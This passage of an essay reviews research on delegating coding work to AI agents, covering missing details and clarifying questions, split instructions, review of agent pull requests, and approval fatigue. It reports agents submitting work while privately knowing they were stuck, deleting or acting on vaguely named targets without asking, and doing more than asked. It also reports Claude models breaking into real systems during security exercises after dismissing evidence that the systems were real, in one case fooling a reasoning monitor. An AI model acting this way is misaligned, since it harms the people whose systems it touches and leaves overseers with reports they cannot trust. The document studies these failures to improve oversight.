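Agents could avoid much of this harm by noticing the gap and asking. In their main experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told agents that details were missing and required them to ask about them. In a second experiment, they gave agents either the full issue or the summary and told them to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary questions about 8% of the full issues. A prompt that stressed the importance of asking cut these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, whatever the prompt.

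Newer models still have this weakness. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two conflicting requirements. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those about one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

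| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The losses are this large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking for clarification. An agent also had to resolve every gap in a task. If it found each gap 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all four gaps in a task only 41% of the time. In fact, no model found even half the gaps in the coding tasks.

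GPT-5.4 usually acted on a wrong belief without detecting that anything was missing. In 45% of its failures in one category, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. A developer who reads only the final result would miss that acknowledgement. Requiring the agent to list its assumptions and unanswered questions could reduce the risk, although the list would leave out any gap the agent hadn't detected.

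Having an agent ask all its questions before it starts work is unlikely to be enough. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. The researchers chose gaps that would emerge during the work, so the difference may be smaller for other tasks. But a single sign-on task can have such gaps too. For example, the agent may not learn that two accounts can share an email address until it reads the database, and by then the developer may have stopped watching.

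An agent also asks fewer questions when it is told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs with the waiting user and 124 with the busy one. Its average score for partial progress was 65% with the waiting user and 56% with the busy one.

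### Guessing which thing to change

A wrong guess does more harm when the agent can delete things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much harm a mistake could do, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. The agents used fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and could act without approval.

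How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", they did so in 9%. Making the action vaguer had a smaller effect, lowering this figure from 51% to 29%. Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more harm, acting in 64.0% of runs when the possible harm was large and 65.5% when it was small.

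The software around the model also affected how often it asked questions. A small Codex model asked a question in 32% of runs in OpenAI's coding tool but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source tool. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's tool makes asking easier, though they didn't test this separately.

These results give the developer reason to state exactly what the agent may change. "Remove the old login settings" could refer to test settings or to a customer's live configuration, and naming the file to make this clear takes a few seconds.

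### When instructions arrive in pieces

Models do worse when they learn the requirements gradually. This is a problem for supporters of small tasks, who argue that the developer can supply missing knowledge as she reviews each part. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems. A simulated user revealed each instruction one piece at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asked how long someone needed to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages revealed how many snowballs he wanted, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

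Models' performance was 39% lower on average when they received an instruction over several messages than when they received it all at once. Breaking the instructions into pieces and rewording them wasn't the main cause, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

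The models lost more consistency than capability. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. They often assumed the missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on that answer after the user supplied the correct information.

This is a problem for incremental delegation because the developer's reviews can have the same effect. Suppose she asks for single sign-on and, after seeing the first version, mentions that employees share email addresses. After the next version, she adds that existing users must keep their passwords. Each message changes what the earlier code should have done, and the agent has to find and undo the assumptions it built into that code.

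Giving the agent a series of well-specified subtasks is different because each request adds work without changing the earlier ones. She can ask for the signature check and state every rule it must follow, then do the same for the session code. Laban and colleagues tested something similar by having two models translate a document two sentences at a time. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once, probably because the models could translate most sentences separately.

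The risk therefore depends on whether a later message changes earlier work, which depends on how the developer divides the task. If she decides how the application identifies people before the agent starts, she can assign the parts one at a time with little risk of this kind. Waiting until the third review may give her a better rule, but the agent may become less reliable because the decision changes work it has already done.

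The experiments with questions show that late information is still better than none. The developer can also avoid some of the damage by starting again with complete instructions. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93% with the original instructions, 91% when they were split into pieces but given in one list, and 59% when the pieces arrived in separate messages. Repeating every earlier piece in each new message raised the 59% to 65%, and restating all of them at the end raised it to 77%. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend collecting everything into one instruction and opening a new conversation. The agent then has to redo the work, though this may take only minutes.

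These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones still show the effect. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.1 and 5.5 on tasks where the user added or revised requirements, or changed the request altogether. Most models did worse than when they received the final request at the start, by up to about 30%. On software issues, GPT 5.1 often reached its limit of 100 tool calls before finishing.

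*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) examined how often models break working code as requirements are added. Six mostly older models each received 542 programming tasks whose requirements grew over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. A developer who reviews only the latest change could miss these losses, so the tests for earlier parts should run again after every new request.

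*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search for documents before answering. Most did worse when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. For some search methods, combining the pieces into one question eliminated the loss.

### Do longer instructions help?

Even if missing details cause failures, more documentation may not prevent them. Many projects have an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads at the start of each session. It might explain how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without such files. Agents with the files followed the instructions well and did more testing and exploration as a result, but they did not solve significantly more tasks.

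*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) examined whether it matters how agents receive this information, for example as a full file at the start or as a hint about where to look things up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, counts both studies among the null or conflicting results on context files. Khatri also cites an earlier study in which the files saved time and tokens, so they may be useful even if they don't raise the success rate.

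These results don't contradict the experiments that removed details. A general file describes the project, and a capable agent can often learn the same things by reading the code. The details those experiments removed were specific to the task and often impossible to find elsewhere. For example, an agent could learn what to do when two accounts match from one sentence about that case, but not from ten pages about coding style.

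Instructions can also help by telling an agent how to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its documents carefully, including by looking at them as images. It then inspected its work as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The share of slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and professionals preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The prompt gave GPT-5 a way to judge whether its work was finished, which it had lacked, without adding any information about the individual tasks.

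### When the stated scope is wrong

An instruction can also be clear but false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts also didn't say which systems were part of the exercise.

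The models had evidence that the systems were real, but they tended to dismiss it or interpret it in ways that let them continue. One model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of that session with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Clearer instructions about scope might therefore have helped in that case.

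Clearer instructions might not have been enough to prevent the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding session, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The false statement and the model's determination to finish the task may both have encouraged the misreading, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

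The incidents also show how a false premise can weaken oversight. Anthropic found that an automated monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the monitor accepted the reasoning's claim that everything was simulated. A person could make the same mistake. If the developer writes that the agent is connected to a test database when it's connected to the live one, she may see nothing wrong with a report of deleted accounts. It's safer to give the agent credentials that work only on the test database. Anthropic likewise believes these incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

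### Separating size from clarity

Unclear instructions can't explain the whole effect of task size, because difficulty and length matter even when instructions are reasonably clear. METR's tasks have goals that a program can score, and agents still succeed less often as the tasks get longer. However, METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks of similar length.

Clarity has a large effect of its own. In the SWE-Bench Pro experiment by Pu and colleagues, removing one or two details from the instructions lowered success by 14 to 24 percentage points, though the work itself stayed the same. On METR's curve, tasks with an 80% success rate are one-fifth as long as those with a 50% success rate, so a similar drop would require making a task roughly three to nine times longer. The comparison is rough because Pu and colleagues chose details that seemed to matter and counted the best of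 three attempts, while METR's curve describes single attempts.

Missing details can also produce the pattern we would expect if length itself caused failure. Suppose a task contains one unstated decision for every hour of work, and the agent guesses each one correctly 85% of the time. If it makes no other mistakes, it will succeed on 85% of one-hour tasks, 52% of four-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. A constant 15% risk of failure per hour would produce the same figures, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from success rates by length alone. The remedies differ, though, because dividing the task would leave the same number of unstated decisions unless the developer noticed and settled some of them while dividing it.

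Some evidence suggests that gaps add up in this way. On MCP-Atlas, all five models scored 4 to 22 percentage points lower with two missing details than with one. It is less certain that larger tasks have more gaps, since *RealSWE* found no such pattern in benchmark tasks.

None of these experiments varied size and clarity together. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers don't separate clear instructions from vague ones either. If the researchers explain long tasks less completely, some of the lower success on those tasks comes from unclear instructions. *Sharp Tools* has the same problem, because the developers who worked incrementally also shared more of what they knew. A developer could put that information in a single long instruction if she knew in advance what the agent would need.

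## Are smaller changes reviewed better?

However the developer delegates single sign-on, she has to decide whether to read the code. Supporters of small tasks expect her to catch more errors in a change to three files than in a change to thirty. But a large task doesn't have to produce a large change. An agent can spend hours finding a one-line fix, or build a whole feature and submit it as five pull requests. She could therefore accept the argument for delegating whole tasks and still ask for small changes.

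"Reviewed better" could mean that reviewers approve a change sooner, spend less time on it, or catch more of its flaws. Only catching more flaws makes the login feature safer, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary change contains.

### What studies of human code measured

Much of the advice to keep changes small goes back to a study of programmers at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells code review tools. The study covered about 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Reviewers recorded fewer defects per thousand lines as changes grew, and SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time.

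Defects found per thousand lines is a poor measure of review quality because it also depends on how many defects the code contained. Suppose reviewers find two defects in a 100-line change and ten in a 1,000-line change, so the rate falls from 20 per thousand lines to 10. They may have missed a larger share of the defects in the larger change, or they may have caught every defect in both changes and the smaller one simply had more per line. SmartBear didn't know how many defects the reviewers had missed, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

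*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied review at Google using records of nine million changes, interviews and a survey. The median change was 24 lines, and most changes had a single reviewer. Developers typically waited less than an hour for a first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. This shows that a big company can work in small changes and review them quickly, but not that its reviewers catch more defects as a result. Outside Google, *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found only a weak correlation (0.26) between the size of a pull request and the time it took to merge.

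The content of reviewers' comments is somewhat better evidence. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues, which found that a smaller share of comments were useful when a change touched more files. However, a useful comment doesn't necessarily identify a defect, and a large change can still attract more useful comments in total.

The most direct test is *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), an experiment in which 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed changes that were either left whole or divided into coherent parts. Dividing the changes made no clear difference to the number of defects reviewers found, though it did reduce false alarms. An experiment with 28 people could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is still a reason to doubt that dividing a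 change is enough to make reviewers find more defects.

### Larger agent changes merge less often

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset that records which agent wrote each one. Several studies analyse the same subset of about 33,600 pull requests, which agents opened in popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Because these studies share data, their findings don't independently confirm one another. The agents were also much weaker than today's.

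*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of these pull requests. The unmerged ones tended to be larger, but the tendency was weak. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would have more changed lines a little under 59% of the time and more changed files 55% of the time (ignoring ties). It would have more failed automated checks 62% of the time, a slightly stronger difference than for size.

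Small changes often involve easier kinds of work, which could explain some of this difference. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance. If documentation made up four-fifths of small changes and one-fifth of large ones, and performance work made up the rest, projects would merge 78% of small changes and 61% of large ones even if size had no effect.

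The mix of agents matters too, because projects merged 83% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. But differences between agents can't fully explain the pattern. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, adjusted for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed the pull request, and still found that larger changes merged less often. Farrag also cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues (2026) that found a negative relation with size for every agent.

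Pull requests rarely fail because a reviewer finds a mistake in the code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available. Of these, 228 had received no meaningful human response, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated builds or tests. Only 34 were incorrect or incomplete, problems that reviewers had typically pointed out. One maintainer did complain about size, writing that they "would really prefer smaller granular PRs". *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) attributed 36% of a separate sample of 353 rejections to clear failures by the agent and 31% to the project's workflow. The remaining 33% had no visible reason.

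Most measures of size are also less useful for predicting acceptance than the lengths of a pull request's title and description. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) found this in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, when they trained models on information available when a pull request is opened. But the models predicted acceptance poorly. About 92% of the pull requests were merged, so always guessing "merged" scored 0.957 on a standard accuracy measure, and the best model scored 0.958. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the best model ranked them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

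*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that attributes of the submitter mattered most to whether a pull request was merged, for both people and agents. Each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents' pull requests. The researchers suggest that extensive discussion of an agent's change reflects how much needs correcting, and they advise maintainers to give agents smaller tasks. The advice is plausible, but these figures don't test whether smaller tasks help.

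### Discussion and merge conflicts

Size is more closely related to how much discussion a change needs. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, measured effort by counting reviews and comments, and found a correlation of about 0.6 with size. They also tested how well a model using size alone could identify the fifth of pull requests that would need the most effort. It ranked a high-effort pull request above a lower-effort one 93% of the time on later pull requests, but only 65% of the time in projects it hadn't seen. A team can probably learn what counts as a large change in its own project, but it can't count on another team's limit working.

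Pansuriya and colleagues likewise found that size mattered more for predicting effort than for predicting acceptance, but their models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Both are rough measures of effort, since a reviewer can spend an hour reading a change without commenting, or leave it open all weekend and then read it in two minutes.

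Larger changes also have more merge conflicts, which happen when two people or agents edit the same lines and the software can't combine the edits automatically. *AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests that projects had not merged, and found conflicts in 27.7% of them. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines, almost 30% at 25 lines, and 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines. It was slightly lower for even larger changes.

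Because the conflict rate levels off so early, dividing a change may not reduce conflicts. A 150-line change would have about a 33% chance of a conflict. Six 25-line changes would each have about a 30% chance, so the developer should expect an average of about 1.8 conflicts rather than 0.33. Those conflicts would probably be smaller, and if she merges the parts quickly, other people have less time to edit the same lines. The simulation also excluded all merged pull requests, which presumably had fewer conflicts. Even so, these figures don't support splitting a medium-sized change just to avoid conflicts.

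### Merging without checking

A high merge rate for small changes doesn't show that people checked them first. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of being opened. Among merged pull requests with no review or comment, the figure was 80%. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Only 39.7% of all agent pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and some of those accounts were probably bots.

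A developer who merges a pull request in six minutes may already have checked the code by watching the agent write it and testing it before opening the pull request. GitHub doesn't record that kind of checking.

The fastest merges also tend to be smaller. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agent pull requests merged within a minute. These changed a median of 68 lines, compared with 104 for the rest. Nearly all of them came from Codex, which had 43% of its pull requests merged this quickly, compared with only 0.1% for Copilot. Codex opens pull requests through the developer's own account, so many developers were probably merging work they had requested themselves. If small changes merge sooner partly because nobody reviews them, their speed isn't evidence that they are reviewed better.

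Reviewers don't often change what the agent submitted, either. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests that had at least one human comment, from projects with at least 500 stars. In 79% of them, the agent made no requested changes and no reviewer added code. Some of these pull requests may have been right the first time, and the record can't show how carefully anyone read them.

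How an agent's pull request is received often depends more on the project than on the change. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* estimates that differences between projects account for about 78% of the variation in whether an agent's pull request drew any response. *Merged, Not Measured* found that a project's treatment of agents' earlier pull requests best predicted whether it merged an agent's performance fix. The fix's tests and measurements made no detectable difference. If small and large changes are compared across many projects, any difference in review could therefore reflect how careful the projects are rather than the size of the changes.

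Review rates also differ between contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. For a group the researchers call "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests made jointly by people and AI without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members.

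Bugs that appear after merging are better evidence than merge rates. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely. This comparison doesn't show whether small changes introduce fewer bugs than large ones. A fair comparison by size would have to count bugs per line, because splitting one large pull request into five small ones gives an agent just as many chances to make a mistake.

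### Flaws outside the change

A reviewer can read every changed line and still miss a problem that depends on code elsewhere. Farrag describes a pull request in which an agent changed some documentation. A reviewer pointed out that the more common approach used a different function, defined in a file the pull request hadn't touched. The reviewer couldn't have learned this from the changed text alone.

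Farrag measured how often this happens by checking the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests against the existing code in 2,034 projects. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something that already existed outside the change. The odds of this were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in a project's number of code files (95% interval 15% to 59%), though most of the rise was between small and medium-sized projects. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. The method also counts only the problems reviewers noticed, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

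Splitting a change leaves more of the relevant code out of each part. Suppose one pull request adds the provider settings and allows a provider that doesn't verify email addresses. Two days later, another matches people to accounts by email. Each looks reasonable alone, and only someone who considers both can see the flaw. The five parts of single sign-on form ten pairs that could conflict like this. With five separate pull requests, the reviewer never sees both parts of a pair together, as they would in one large pull request.

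But the reviewer of a thirty-file pull request can easily overlook the conflict even though she can see both sides of it. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, people reviewing divided changes looked for context more, which may partly make up for seeing less at once. The reviewer's knowledge probably matters too. Farrag cites research in which the share of reviewers without expertise in a part of the software was strongly related to the number of defects found there after release. Someone who remembers how the provider settings work might catch the email flaw in a pull request of any size.

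### A company that doubled its pull requests

The studies of public projects can't show what happens when one team starts producing far more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

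| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He et al.'s main estimate, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

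The median pull request grew by about three-quarters, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. The developers evidently didn't split the same work into more pull requests, which is the easiest way to meet a target like this. AI seems to have made changes larger even though the target rewarded smaller ones. A team that wants small changes from its agents will probably have to ask for them.

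Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. If the percentages in the table cover the same periods as the growth in volume, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests in total, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

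The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones nevertheless fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or people's reviews may never have prevented many reversals. The results could also mean that many faults, like the email flaw, remain undiscovered.

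Reviewers were no less careful with AI-written code than with other code. They wrote about 9% more comments on pull requests labelled as AI-written than on others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and those pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The decline in human review affected the whole company. Its cause is hard to isolate because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests and the pull requests were larger. The findings also come from a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit developers' spending on it.

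### When AI reviews the code first

This company handled much of the extra work by having AI review the code. If AI reviewers handle large changes well, the size of a change could matter less. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on a pull request before a person decides whether to merge it. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not.

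At any given moment, an open pull request of average size was 15.7% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it. This advantage shrank by only about two percentage points with each doubling of the number of added lines. By Xu and colleagues' estimates, it would still be about 6.5% at 16 times the average size and would disappear only at around 130 times. Each doubling had a larger effect on merging itself, lowering the chance at any given moment by about 7% for pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed.

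None of this shows that Copilot or the maintainers caught more defects. A maintainer might merge sooner because Copilot had found and explained the problems, or because its approval made careful reading seem unnecessary. Pull requests from bot accounts, however, merged more slowly when Copilot reviewed them. Most of these bots followed fixed rules, so the result is weak evidence about modern coding agents.

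After the maintainers adopted Copilot Reviewer, human pull requests got smaller but the maintainers had more to review. The average human pull request had 14% fewer added lines and changed 34% fewer files. However, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, or roughly 25% more comments in total. Some of the extra comments may have been Copilot's own. The increase in human pull requests soon faded, while the increase from bots continued. The study can't show that the smaller size of the changes caused the extra review work.

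### Does splitting a change save work?

Five small pull requests contain at least as many lines as one large one, and the reviewer has to get her bearings each time. Splitting therefore saves time only if reading gets disproportionately harder as a change grows. Suppose it takes her $h$ minutes to get started on a change and $cL^a$ minutes to read its $L$ lines. If she divides the change into $n$ equal parts, the total time is

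$$T(n) = nh + cL^a n^{1-a}$$

A change that is twice as long takes twice as long to read if $a$ is 1, and 2.8 times as long if $a$ is 1.5. The table assumes the whole change takes an hour to read and getting started takes five minutes.

| Number of parts | Total minutes if $a=1$ | Total minutes if $a=1.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 85 | 52 |
| 20 | 160 | 113 |

With $a=1.5$, splitting the change into five parts saves 13 minutes, but splitting it into twenty takes much longer than leaving it whole. We can't determine the real value of $a$ from comment counts and merge times, because they don't measure how long people spend reading or how carefully they read. If reviewers skim large changes, a large change can appear to need less review time per line than a small one.

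Reading could get disproportionately harder as a change grows because the reviewer has to compare each section with all the others. Dividing the change saves time by removing many of those comparisons, but one of them might have revealed that two parts identify people differently. She would have to make some of those comparisons in a final review of the whole feature, which would use up some of the 13 minutes saved.

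Splitting a change can still be worthwhile when several people share the reviewing, because five reviewers can finish sooner than one even if they spend more time in total. The gain is smaller if the parts have to merge in order. By Xu and colleagues' figures, halving a change makes it about 7% more likely to merge at any given moment. If that chance stays constant over time, each half will wait about 93% as long as the whole change would have. Two halves waiting at once would save a little time, but if the second can't start until the first has merged, they would take almost twice as long as the whole change.

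A more reliable way to save work is to separate code that needs careful reading from code that doesn't. Suppose the login feature has 600 changed lines, of which 120 decide who gets into which account and the rest are routine. Reading all of it carefully, at five lines a minute, would take the developer two hours. Reading only the 120 lines at that speed and skimming the rest at 40 lines a minute would take 36 minutes. She could split the code into two pull requests, or use one that clearly marks the important files. Either way, the part she reads carefully should include the provider settings that the account-matching rules rely on, even if that makes it larger.

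## Do more checkpoints keep people in control?

The developer can approve the agent's plan before it starts, approve each action before it happens, inspect each part of the feature as the agent completes it, or read the finished code. For a single sign-on feature, these checks expose different mistakes.

| When she checks | What she could catch | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts, on the plan | A plan to match people to accounts by email, or one with no step for people who already have passwords | Code that doesn't follow the plan |
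| Before each action | A command that deletes live customer accounts | A bad matching rule that the agent builds up through several ordinary edits |
| After each subtask | A matching rule that accepts unverified addresses, before the agent builds sessions on it | A conflict with a part that doesn't exist yet |
| At the end, on the finished feature | Parts that identify people in different ways | Damage the agent has already done to live accounts |

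Each check works only if the reviewer notices the error, and a recorded approval doesn't show that the reviewer looked. The most useful studies therefore include planted errors and measure how many people stop them.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

By default, Claude Code asks permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. The company says people stop paying close attention after many prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue.

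The 93% figure alone doesn't prove that anyone was inattentive. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of it too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. A reviewer who rejects all 20, along with 50 harmless ones because she would prefer another approach, approves 93%. So does a reviewer who approves all 20 and rejects 70 harmless ones.

Users' accounts of their own habits are better evidence of fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts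 per session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports leave out sessions in which prompts prevented a problem, so they can't show how often approval fails.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may also keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to get work done, such as when they have a deadline, rather than because they trust the agent more. Participants also described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the workspace they had been given access to. A permission system that only controls where an agent can act wouldn't stop this.

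### Harmful requests that look harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people reject unsafe requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

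Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided the volunteers among four displays, each with more information or better organisation than the one before.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
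| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals is uncertain, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the last two displays.

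Most real prompts resemble the first two displays. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Products reserve their more informative displays for file edits and plans. More informative prompts also take longer to read. At the speeds in the table, 200 approvals would take 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the fullest display, so a developer would have time for the fullest display on only a few requests.

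People may catch a smaller share of unsafe requests in ordinary use than in this study, where participants had agreed to judge requests and half of them were unsafe. A developer who has approved a hundred harmless commands in a row has less reason to expect a problem in the next one.

Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The study compared three arrangements:

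- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- People who saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven, blocked 53.9%.
- People who set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information blocked 39.6%, counting the actions that their rules blocked automatically.

The people in the last group could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how much they had blocked.

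People who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly less than people who saw 18, which suggests that the number of prompts wasn't the main problem. However, 18 quick decisions can't reproduce the fatigue of hundreds. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it read private messages. The comparison with the rule-setting group is not fully randomized, because Ting Yan later recruited extra people for that group alone.

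### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined how people supervise Claude Code. The typical turn, or uninterrupted stretch of work, stayed short, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks.

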